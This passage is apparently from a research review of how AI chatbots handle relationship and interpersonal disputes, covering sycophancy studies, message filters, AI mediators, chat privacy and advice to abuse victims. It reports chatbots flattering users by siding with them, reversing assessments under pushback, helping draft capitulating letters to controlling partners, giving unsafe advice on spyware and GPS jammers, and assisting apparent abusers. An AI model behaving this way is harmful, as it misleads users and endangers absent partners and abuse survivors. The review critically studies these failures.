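The API figure is also higher than the 65% for DeepSeek-V3 a year earlier, so newer models don't necessarily side with users less. Reasoning before answering may reduce this tendency. Wang measured 49% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, and 66% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. Klem and Peters tested DeepSeek with its reasoning switched off.

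### Training a model to consider the other person

Simply telling models to validate less has worked poorly. *ELEPHANT* found that this instruction removed validation even where it was appropriate. With "when it is appropriate to do so" added, models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every reply or hardly any.

They also tried rewriting the user's message in the third person. When the forum had blamed the poster, this reduced the gap between GPT-4o's validation rate and people's from 76 percentage points to 32. But the share of disputes in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, so it had become less comforting but was nearly as likely to agree with whoever was speaking.

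Anthropic changed Claude's training instead. Its researchers identified how users pressed Claude to agree, for example by criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships based on these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for the model.

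They then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation with the earlier replies presented as its own, which made it harder to change course. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one example, a user asked whether their texts were clingy and objected to the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed itself, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed to the anxious thoughts the user had described.

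The test used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the rate in everyday relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else changed between the models. Its report gives no figure for how often the new models criticise users unfairly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured this opposite fault. Their method is based on the idea that models side with users because they neglect everyone else the advice will affect. For each dispute, a model lists the people involved, such as Marek and Dana's parents, and writes ten possible replies. A second copy of the model then judges whether each person, including the user, would find each reply acceptable. Training makes replies that everyone accepts more probable and replies that anyone rejects less probable, without anyone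 having to supply a correct verdict.

The researchers report that, across four model families, the share of blamed posters whom the models cleared fell from 75% to 34%, and the share of disputes in which they cleared both sides fell from 63% to 27%. As a side effect, Qwen3-8B sometimes answered as a person in the story and complained about its own hurt feelings. It did this in 27% of replies to statements about harmful actions, until a further round of training reduced the rate to 5%.

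After the training, Qwen3-8B also blamed more posters whom the forum had cleared. On the paired stories, it blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both. If each happened in roughly a quarter of pairs, in line with the summary figure of 27%, the model still failed to distinguish between the two people about half the time. Coin tosses would produce similar figures, but they would also pick the wrong person in half of the remaining pairs. The trained model matched the forum's verdicts significantly better than the alternatives the researchers tested, but it would blame some users who didn't deserve it.

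Another risk is that a model avoids taking the user's side by becoming cold. *FIGS* (2026) describes replies written to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, hedging and framing. They passed those measures, but most failed a separate check on whether they validated the user to an appropriate degree. Such a reply might correctly tell Dana that her message was a threat and that she owes Marek an apology, without mentioning that she had waited forty minutes for him at the table with her parents.

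## What happens when a model steps into a dispute

When a chatbot tells Dana she was right, it affects Marek only through what she does next. A model that reads the couple's messages can change the quarrel directly, by holding back a message or by writing to both of them. Researchers have tested such systems with couples, strangers who disagree about politics, and people acting out invented disputes. They have also had people practise arguing with a model and then face a person without help.

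### How SpeakSoftly handles a message

SpeakSoftly is a chat website that both partners log in to. When one of them sends a message, the site holds it while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, checks it for aggression. If the model classifies the message as aggressive, a pop-up appears on the sender's screen and the partner sees nothing. Otherwise, the partner receives the message at once. Chan and colleagues chose Gemini partly because developers can adjust its safety filters, which might otherwise stop it from processing abusive text.

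Under its instructions, the model should intervene as little as possible. It should flag judgments, labels, commands and accusations, which count as verbal aggression, as well as obvious sarcasm meant to hurt. It should let through affection, jokes and complaints about one's own feelings, such as "I'm so tired and feel down." So Dana's "I'm furious" should reach Marek immediately, while "You're so selfish" should trigger the pop-up.

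As far as the published instructions show, the filter receives only the message someone is about to send, so it would miss controlling behavior that builds up over many polite messages.

In its fuller versions, the pop-up guesses at the sender's feelings and unmet needs, points out the wording that caused the alert, summarises the four components of Nonviolent Communication and suggests one new sentence. For "You're so selfish", it might suggest, "I felt alone with my parents tonight, and I need to know I can count on you." Dana can use this, write something else, or press "skip" and send her message unchanged. Chan and colleagues left out a button that would swap in the suggestion, because they wanted people to rewrite their messages themselves.

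Either partner can also click a robot icon to open a guide that only the person who clicked can see. It quotes lines from the recent conversation and explains what both people may be feeling and needing, focusing mostly on the other partner.

The researchers built three versions. The first shows only a warning, "Verbal aggression detected". The second adds the suggested rewording and the guide in a neutral, professional tone. The third offers the same help in the voice of a warm friend, and gives people thumbs-up emojis and points on a private scoreboard when they revise a flagged message.

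### What the couples reported

Chan and colleagues recruited 21 couples who often had text arguments involving verbal aggression. Three couples withdrew, and the researchers excluded five people whose screens were too small, which left 31 people with an average age of 24. Between June and September 2025, each couple had four 16-minute text arguments about real disagreements. One argument had no intervention, and each of the others used a different version of SpeakSoftly. The researchers chose moderately upsetting topics and balanced them across the four conditions.

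Participants filled in a questionnaire after each argument. The table shows their median scores on a seven-point scale, with an asterisk where a version scored significantly higher than no intervention.

| What participants rated | No intervention | Bare warning | Neutral version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggression, better communication | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71* | 5.71* |
| Understanding of themselves and their partner | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00* |
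| Closer, stronger, happier relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67* | 5.67* |

The bare warning was not significantly better than no intervention on any of these measures, so a pause alone doesn't seem to be enough. Both versions with concrete rewording improved reported communication and closeness, but they also included the private guide, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rewording.

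Only the warm version significantly raised participants' reported understanding of themselves and their partners. Chan and colleagues conclude that an empathetic tone is necessary for this kind of change. That goes further than their results, because the warm version did not score significantly higher than the neutral one on any measure. The warm version also came with points and thumbs-up emojis, which one participant said made them feel competitive.

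All of these outcomes are self-reported. The communication scale consisted mostly of statements that verbal aggression had decreased, and the median score was 5 out of 7 even with no intervention. Perhaps couples argue more politely during a study, or people tend to agree with statements like these. At least one participant typed aggressive lines on purpose to see how the system would reword them. The site stored every conversation, so a better test would be to have independent raters count the attacks in each one without knowing which version the couple had used.

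Chan and colleagues did not measure the detector's accuracy either. They write that language models "can effectively identify verbal aggression in complex conflict scenarios", but the only source they cite in that sentence is a general survey of language models. One interviewed participant hadn't considered their own words harsh until the assistant flagged them, and avoided such phrases afterwards. The participant may have learned something about their partner, or the alert may have been false and led them to drop a fair complaint.

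Seven of the couples then used SpeakSoftly in real quarrels over four weeks. That was too few for statistical tests, so the evidence from this phase consists of interviews. Some participants found the neutral version more practical because it was shorter and more direct. One said, "I may not have the patience to read long texts." The couples could keep any quarrel off the site, and using it meant switching to a separate website mid-argument, so the study probably missed their worst fights. A filter might help most in those fights, or it might simply annoy people.

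### An NVC instruction for a chatbot

A developer can also apply NVC to a chatbot that advises one person. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts. It tells the model to stick to observable facts, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at other people's motives and ask questions before giving advice if important details are missing. It also tells the model not to encourage humiliation or default to recommending confrontation.

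The researchers tested three small open models with this prompt and with a standard one. Other models, rather than people, played users who were angry about a colleague, partner, relative or neighbour. The researchers ran 500 five-turn conversations for each combination of assistant, prompt and simulated user. DeepSeek-V3 then scored how the user's mood had changed over each conversation, from −2 (much more hostile) to +2 (much calmer).

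Each cell in the table shows the result with the standard prompt first, then with the NVC prompt. The last column gives the share of conversations with the resistant user that ended in escalation.

| Assistant | Compliant user | Middling user | Resistant user | Resistant user escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | −0.53 → −0.35 | 64.4% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | −0.69 → −0.48 | 70.0% → 62.0% |
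| Mistral 7B | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −1.15 → −0.93 | 83.8% → 76.4% |

The NVC prompt helped in all nine combinations, but not by much. For Llama with the resistant user, escalation fell by 8 percentage points, or 40 conversations out of 500. Most of that drop was a shift to stalemate, and the share of users who calmed down rose only from 24.4% to 26.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second judge, rated more conversations as escalating, but its ratings showed a similar drop, from 75.6% to 66.6%.

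The study's main weakness is that models played the users and also judged the results. Sun and colleagues noticed that larger models kept up an angry role longer, so they varied resistance by model size, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the compliant user and Llama 3.1 8B as the resistant one. In the first row of the table, Llama 3.1 8B was therefore on both sides of the conversation. A model's persistence in a role may also have little in common with why a person stays angry.

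The judging is also questionable in the one case the paper prints, in which a manager is angry about an employee's missed deadline. According to the main text, the manager became more aggressive under the standard prompt and threatened "consequences", but the appendix describes the same conversation as stagnating. In the abridged transcripts, the word "consequences" appears only in the NVC conversation, which the judge gave the top score of +2. In both conversations, the manager ends by worrying that the employee won't take the matter seriously.

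We also can't tell whether NVC itself produced the result, because Sun and colleagues did not test a simpler instruction, such as "stay calm and ask questions", which might have worked just as well. The score follows the user's mood, so it doesn't measure whether the advice was fair to the employee. The appendix includes an instruction for checking whether replies attributed malice to others or encouraged humiliation, but the paper gives no results for that check.

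### Rewording political arguments

The largest experiment on rewording ran in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 people in the US and paired each with a stranger who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, for rewording their messages. Each suggestion restated the other person's point, acknowledged their right to hold it, or made the message more polite.

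This system offered suggestions on every other turn for any message longer than four words, with no detector for hostility. People could still send their original message, but they accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

The suggestions mainly benefited the partners of the people who received them. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents. This second effect grew to about 6 points in conversations that ran to full length. Those who received the suggestions also became more respectful of opponents, but they didn't rate the conversation as better. The SpeakSoftly study couldn't separate the effect of using the tool from the effect of having a partner who used it, because both partners had the tool and each sent and received reworded messages.

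When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect, which isn't surprising after one short chat with a stranger. Couples who use a filter every week may become more considerate or just come to depend on it, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### Practising before the argument

People can practise an argument with a model beforehand, then have the real one without software. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system in which GPT-4 plays the other person in a conflict. They based it on a theory that sorts what people say into appeals to interests ("I know you've been busy, can we work this out?"), appeals to rights ("that's against the rules") and uses of power ("I'll tell everyone"). According to the theory, people should talk about interests, because threats tend to provoke threats in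 return.

When simply told to act out a conflict, GPT-4 gave in too quickly, even when the user had offered nothing. The researchers therefore split each turn into steps. The model classifies the user's last message, estimates how close the conflict is to a resolution, chooses a strategy for the character and then writes the reply. The character softens if the user keeps appealing to interests. Users can also see alternative versions of their message and how the character might have responded.

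In the test, 40 people watched a four-minute video about the theory and received a list of strategies. Half also practised with Rehearsal. Everyone then argued by text with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in. The researcher followed a fixed approach, starting with hostility, answering threats with threats and softening in response to repeated cooperation.

| Average uses per person in the final argument | Video only | Video and Rehearsal |
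|---|---|---|
| Appeals to interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Concrete proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and coercion | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

These large differences are in what people wrote, not in how they rated themselves. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written quiz about the strategies, so practice seems to have helped people use what they already knew. However, each group had only 20 people, the video group was not required to spend as long preparing, and the argument was invented. The researcher also responded to cooperation exactly as the theory predicts, which a real partner may not do.

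Later work on rehearsal has not repeated this test with couples. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes a system that lets people upload a real quarrel with a partner, mark their own negative behaviour and replay the scene with a model. So far only three experts have assessed the system.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study of 94 trainee counsellors, suggests that trainees need feedback when they practise with simulated patients. Half of them practised without feedback, and the other half also received structured comments from a model. The comments prevented a decline in empathy, so practising without them may have made the trainees worse listeners. Someone who rehearses a quarrel by asking an ordinary chatbot to play the other person gets no such comments, and the chatbot may also give in too easily.

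### Preparing each side for mediation

Professional mediators often talk to each party alone before bringing them together, but many skip this step. In a survey cited in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 61% of mediators in family cases skipped it. Bergen and Kraus tested whether GPT-4o could hold these private conversations instead. They asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours, and to talk for 8 to 10 minutes with either the model or a professional mediator.

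Both groups trusted the mediator more afterward and felt more confident of an outcome that would suit everyone. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the roommates, although that is one of the main purposes of the exercise. A separate copy of GPT-4o estimated what participants wanted more accurately than the human mediators did, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

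But the model affirmed participants in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Afterward, participants who had talked to the model rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus suspect that affirmation hardened people's positions, which would fit the finding that side-taking replies make people less willing to repair a conflict. However, Bergen and Kraus report no significance test for the difference, and people who care more about quiet hours may still be willing to compromise.

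Another copy of the model already reviewed every message before it went out, but it rejected only 2.6% of them, probably because each affirming message looked harmless on its own. Bergen and Kraus then made the reviewer stricter and told the model to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%, and the increase in trust was smaller and no longer significant. The paper doesn't report whether the students still came to rate the issues as more important, the effect that had prompted the change.

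### A model that writes to both sides

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a model as a mediator in the basketball jersey dispute in which Rakshit and colleagues had tracked anger. In this version, 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the angry buyer. The mediator was either a model or a paid online worker with no training in mediation, and some disputes had no mediator. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed intervention. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote to both sides.

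The researchers had GPT-4.1 score each of the seller's messages for anger, fear and sadness. The average score fell significantly, from 0.24 before the model's interventions to 0.18 after them. Because anger often fades after a peak, they also had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. The score did not fall significantly after those points, or after the online workers' messages.

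The drop is probably real for anger, where GPT-4.1's labels correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings. The correlations for sadness and fear were close to zero, so including those two emotions makes the combined score less reliable.

Calmer sellers didn't clearly reach more agreements. Talks collapsed in 47% of the disputes with the AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Compared with having no mediator, groups of this size are consistent with the AI doing anything from lowering the collapse rate by 25 percentage points to raising it by about 11.

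The model behaved more like a deal-maker than a counsellor. It suggested a trade-off, such as a full refund if the buyer paid for the return, at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the online workers. This was possible partly because the researchers had told both kinds of mediator how much each side cared about each issue. A mediator between Dana and Marek would have to find that out, and the two may have nothing similar to trade. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that results from disputes between a person and a model may not apply to disputes between two people, and that trained mediators would be a tougher comparison than online workers.

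Models often misjudge when to intervene. *CC-Mediation* (2026), a collection of conflicts between people from different cultures, tests whether models can identify the right moment. They chose the right turn less than 33% of the time, largely because they tended to pick certain positions in a conversation regardless of what people were saying. Training on examples improved their timing.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had models assess heated arguments on Reddit and write calming messages. Commercial models did better than open ones, but part of the evaluation used simulated users, a weakness it shares with the NVC experiment.

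### The machine as referee

Chan and colleagues rejected a visible mediator because couples might compete for its approval. Hale and Gratch's results don't settle whether that concern was justified, because their sellers had no relationship to protect and the researchers told them only afterwards which of the other parties were AI. Bergen and Kraus also instructed their model not to mention that it was an AI unless somebody asked. Neither experiment shows how two people who know each other would treat a mediator openly presented as an AI.

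Keeping the help private reduces the risk. It also lets Dana soften a message because the software suggested it, without feeling that she has given in to Marek. But a private filter still judges what Dana wrote when it displays "Verbal aggression detected", and Marek could ask how many warnings she received or send her a screenshot of his clean record. One participant saw SpeakSoftly as more than a writing aid and valued it as an objective mediator.

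A detector's errors would make this worse. If it flags one partner's dialect or bluntness more often than the other's quiet contempt, it will seem to confirm that the first partner is the problem. The couple would have trouble noticing this bias because each sees only their own alerts.

### Messages that hide the sender's effort

Chan and colleagues argue that SpeakSoftly avoids the "Empathy Fog" that Wolfe and colleagues describe, because people revise their messages themselves. Participants said they adapted the suggestions rather than copying them. But the researchers report no measure of how closely the final messages followed the suggestions, and they didn't ask in their questionnaire whether people thought their partner's words were sincere.

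The gun-law experiment is somewhat reassuring, since people felt better understood when software had helped their partner. However, only the person receiving suggestions saw an explanation of how they worked, so the partners may not have known about them. The partners were also strangers, who can hope for little more than politeness from each other. In a couple using SpeakSoftly, both people know about the software, and Marek wants to know whether Dana means what she says.

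Rehearsal largely avoids the problem because people use their own words in the real argument, though those words can still sound false. One participant, who had only watched the video, complained that people who try such techniques "end up sounding like brainwashed robots." Practice may help, but the study didn't measure how sincere anyone sounded.

### Grievances that disappear

A filter that softens Dana's message could also make it less clear that Marek has let her down, and research on couples suggests this would be a real loss.

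The psychologist Nickola Overall records couples discussing their problems and tracks their relationships. According to the NZ Herald, Overall has found that couples who air their problems have stronger relationships over time, while suppressing dissatisfaction leaves the problems unaddressed. The title of a 2018 paper by Thompson, Overall and colleagues, listed by the University of Auckland, states that emotional suppression "impedes conflict resolution". In a study by Keith Sanford, described by Medical Xpress (2014), happy couples were likely to reach a "big resolution" no matter how negative they had been during the discussion.

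None of this shows that insults are good for couples. *What Type of Communication during Conflict is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?* (Overall and McNulty, 2017) separates whether a message is direct or indirect from whether it expresses opposition or cooperation. A filter can easily confuse the two. The examples here are invented.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | "You're selfish, and you broke your promise again." | "Whatever. Do what you like." |
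| Cooperation | "This is the fourth dinner you've missed. I want us to fix it." | "Don't worry, I'm sure you were busy." |

A good rewording of the first message would be "This is the fourth dinner you've missed. I want us to fix it." Changing it to "Don't worry, I'm sure you were busy" would be bad because that removes Dana's complaint along with the aggression. An aggression detector would pass both versions, so counting aggressive messages can't show whether a filter helps Dana make her point or keeps her from making it.

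Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3's rewordings didn't change the subject, but the accepted versions contained more hedging and more expressions of agreement than the originals. That may be harmless between strangers discussing gun laws. In a quarrel about a broken promise, though, "I understand you were busy, but perhaps we could plan better" is a much weaker complaint than "You broke your promise", even though both are on the same subject.

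The interviews that Chan and colleagues held before building SpeakSoftly show why people may resist softer wording. One man said that restraining himself during arguments made him feel wronged and brought no benefit, so he gave up trying. One woman habitually threatened to break up because it was the only way to make her partner realise she was serious. SpeakSoftly would probably flag that threat, with good reason. But if her partner ignores anything milder, a gentler message won't make him take her seriously.

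Chan and colleagues reply that their tool encourages people to reinterpret the situation before their anger has fully formed, which is healthier than hiding it. Some participants said that their anger faded once the guide had explained it. But Dana is already angry by the time she has typed "You're so selfish". The questionnaire also had no question about whether people had held back something they needed to say.

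Researchers could test this by asking each partner to privately write down their main complaint before an argument. Afterwards, the other partner would say what they thought the complaint was and how much it mattered. If a filter reduced insults and partners still identified the complaint as accurately as without it, the objection would be much weaker.

The risk is greater in a controlling relationship. Sun and colleagues instruct a model not to frame people as right or wrong and not to speculate about motives. This is sensible for a quarrel over a late dinner. But if someone's partner demands their location every night, a model following this instruction may describe the demand as a difference in needs, and a message filter may help that person object more politely.

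## Overtrust and its consequences

When Dana asks a chatbot about her quarrel with Marek, she may rely on it for more than it can provide. She may believe that it knows what Marek is like, that it has no reason to favour her, that nobody else will read what she types, or that it can look after her as well as her sister could. The first three beliefs can harm Marek even if he never uses the chatbot. People with abusive partners probably face the greatest risk, because bad advice can put them in physical danger.

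### Judging someone the model has never heard from

In the comparison by Scholich and colleagues, a scripted user described a conflict involving his girlfriend and his family. Pi, a companion chatbot, called it unfortunate that the girlfriend had "reacted with anger and threats" and told him he deserved someone who respected him. One therapist thought this could be unfair to the girlfriend because the chatbot knew so little about what had happened. Another pointed out that the couple might have been together for three years or met the night before.

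The chatbots wrote about 1,415 words, compared with the therapists' 393, but asked for details about half as often. Newer chatbots may ask more. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so nobody's questions received a real answer, and the study can't show how much the questions would have improved the advice.

A model can also make a guess about a user's spouse sound like professional consensus. In *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Dupré describes a recording of two married women in a car with their young children. The driver asked ChatGPT to analyse their problems as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. Although no therapist had heard from either woman, ChatGPT told the driver that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses "unfair and emotionally harmful".

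### A verdict used as a weapon

Users tend to call a model objective even when it sides with them, so they may present its verdict to a partner as an independent opinion. The evidence from real quarrels consists of case reports, which show that this can happen but not how often.

Dupré spoke to more than a dozen people in 2025 who said chatbots had played a key role in the end of their relationships. During a car journey, ChatGPT accused one woman of "avoidance through boundaries" because she had asked her wife not to fight in front of the children. One man said his partner told him that, according to ChatGPT, he wasn't supportive. A woman said her husband quoted ChatGPT in couples counselling when the counsellor challenged him, then refused to go back. Another woman's husband sent her "pages and pages" of generated text defending his view of their marriage. She told him she would discuss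 what he had learned from ChatGPT, but only in his own words.

In The Irish Times' *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a reader writes that her husband now feels "fully heard", while she feels "very judged by AI". Deccan Chronicle's *Vadodara Couple's Marital Dispute Takes AI Turn, Divorce Suggested* (2026) describes an Indian teacher who allegedly began recording arguments with his wife and sought a divorce on the advice of AI tools. The couple reconciled after a women's helpline counselled them. In CTV News' *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026), psychologist Lisa Rowbottom says she is seeing more people turn to AI during arguments with their partners.

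Most of Dupré's accounts come from the person the chatbot criticised, often in the middle of a divorce or custody case. Dupré also reviewed chat logs, recordings and court records, but acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the advice to leave may have been sound. Couples helped by a chatbot are less likely to make the news. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* does note that the technology sometimes gets credit for saving marriages, and gives the example of Jessie Hewitson, who turned to ChatGPT for help with "marital niggles".

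Several of the people Dupré interviewed said that their spouses had accused them of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT, an accusation they strongly deny. The chatbot may have exaggerated ordinary unkindness until it sounded like abuse, or it may have given an abused person the first accurate description of their situation. We can't tell which from one spouse's account, and ChatGPT also had only one side, the other spouse's. A rule that chatbots must never criticise an absent partner would prevent some unfair judgments, but it would also fail people who need to hear that their partner's behaviour is controlling.

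### Who can read the conversation

A licensed therapist normally has a legal duty to keep what clients say confidential, except in cases such as a serious threat to someone's safety. US federal courts also recognise a privilege that keeps most conversations with a psychotherapist out of evidence. Whether what Dana tells a chatbot stays confidential depends mainly on the provider's privacy policy, which the provider can change.

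If Dana deletes a chat from a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. According to OpenAI's consumer data FAQ, it may also keep chats that it has already de-identified and separated from an account. It shares some content with service providers, who have to keep it confidential, but says it doesn't share chats for marketing or advertising.

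The legal exception has affected ordinary users. The essay *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* reports that in May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to erase. VentureBeat reported that the order did not cover accounts for large businesses and universities, and that only a small number of OpenAI's legal and security staff could see the stored chats. The essay adds that in January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the other side 20 million de-identified conversations.

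Courts can also allow prosecutors to read an individual's chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's written exchanges with an AI chatbot from government inspection. The Next Web's *A US judge ruled that a fraud defendant’s AI chats with Claude* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision: an AI is not a lawyer, and public AI platforms have no duty of confidentiality. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that AI tools don't count as lawyers because they don't hold licences.

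The ruling concerns legal advice in a criminal case, and other courts don't have to follow it. But a chatbot has no licence to practise therapy either, so someone who claimed therapist-patient privilege for chats about their marriage would face the same objection. In a custody case, the other parent's lawyer could then ask for those chats. VentureBeat reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called for an "AI privilege" similar to the protection for conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

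Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a hostile colleague or manager faces a more immediate risk if they use a work account, because their employer may be able to read the conversation. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's business terms of May 2026 let workplace administrators view, export and delete the conversations of anyone in their workspace.

Small specialised services can have even weaker protections. Chang and colleagues cite an audit in which 16 of 36 chatbots for victims of domestic violence had no privacy policy.

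These rules all concern the account holder, but an account of a quarrel also contains private information about someone else. If Dana pastes in Marek's messages, she gives the provider his words, his excuse about his boss and perhaps details of his drinking or his health. He can't see or delete the chat, and he may not know it exists. Separating the chat from Dana's account doesn't by itself remove Marek's name or workplace from the text. In one of Dupré's cases, a ten-year-old boy heard his parents arguing and texted them, "please don't get a divorce." According to the father, the boy's mother gave the message to ChatGPT and asked it to respond.

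### Turning to a chatbot instead of people

The mother also used a chatbot where a child probably wanted a parent. Another man told Dupré that his wife now uses ChatGPT to write almost all her messages to him about childcare and court matters. The best evidence on whether such reliance is common or harmful comes from research on general chatbot use.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants spent 5.3 minutes a day on average, but individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28.

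People who talked for longer each day had worse outcomes in the fourth week, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The table gives the four coefficients, all statistically significant. Each is the expected difference in a score for one more unit of daily time.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
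| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. If time was measured in minutes, as on the paper's graphs, someone who talked for ten minutes a day instead of five would score about 0.5 points higher for dependence and 0.15 points higher for loneliness. If the researchers standardised time, the differences would be smaller. Most participants were far from dependent, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week.

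The trial can't show that longer use caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship was falling apart during those four weeks might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the team's preregistered research questions. They cover the effects of voice and topic, which the researchers assigned at random, but not the effects of usage time.

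After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with people. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change. Participants were paid $100, so many may have had no particular need for support.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier survey of people who already used companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. It did find an indirect one, in which longer sessions were associated with more compulsive or harmful use, which was in turn associated with loneliness. People who used the chatbots more also had smaller social networks, but the researchers could not tell whether these users had withdrawn from friends or had few to begin with.

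For Dana, a more useful measure would be whether she still rings her sister after a fight and raises the problem with Marek. The shift in preferences towards AI that Shi and colleagues found is closer to this measure. But someone who prefers to tell a chatbot about their next bad day may still keep their friends, and talking to a chatbot might sometimes help a person prepare for a difficult conversation with a partner. A trial would need to follow both partners to find out.

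### Advice for people whose partners abuse them

Someone whose partner tracks their phone may ask a chatbot how to stop it, and a technically correct answer can still put them in danger. If they remove the tracking app, the partner may notice and become violent.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots questions about spyware, hidden trackers, hijacked accounts and similar abuse. They took the questions from Reddit, Quora and published research, but had to write some themselves from researchers' descriptions of abuse. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two specialised ones, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

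Two researchers checked 268 answers against guidance from organisations that support survivors and other authoritative sources. They rated 86% as imperfect, though the paper's introduction gives 81%. The standard was strict, since an answer counted as imperfect if it left out anything important. More worryingly, they judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers and 74% of Aimee's unsafe. Ruth had the largest share of answers with inaccuracies, 62% compared with 44% for GPT-4o, so the specialised chatbots were no better than the general ones.

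The most common safety problems were missing warnings. The researchers recorded 88 cases in which an answer failed to warn the user against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 in which it didn't explain that making changes could escalate the abuse. In 27 cases, the answer should have told the user to delete their search history or check who could see it. Other advice was wrong. The chatbots recommended a VPN 21 times for spyware, hijacked accounts or harassment, but a VPN, which hides a device's internet address, stops none of these. Five times, they suggested GPS jammers, which are illegal in the United States, or software that fakes a phone's location.

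Prakash and colleagues told the general-purpose models to prioritise the user's safety, so people who don't include that instruction may get worse answers. On the other hand, they tested models from 2024 and early 2025 without extended reasoning, and rated only one answer to each question. In a survey of 114 survivors, some described the answers as "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and some worried that the advice ignored the risk of escalation.

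The researchers also included questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as one about spyware that works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots gave some help with such questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of them. That figure may be based on as few as four answers from each, because the sample the researchers rated by hand for these two chatbots contained only six such questions.

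Chang and colleagues tested newer models on the request from a woman who wants to apologise to her boyfriend for refusing to share her location. They recorded whether each reply identified the control and whether it included a letter giving in to him. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote no such letter in 504 replies each. The other five models wrote one in 30% of English replies, 64% of Hindi replies and 80% of Chinese replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote one in 16% of its English replies and 98% of its Chinese replies.

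The models often helped with the control even when they recognised it. Of the letters these five models wrote, 67% came in a reply that called the boyfriend's behaviour controlling or manipulative. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, told the woman in one reply that her boyfriend's argument was a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter to him in which she agreed to turn on location sharing.

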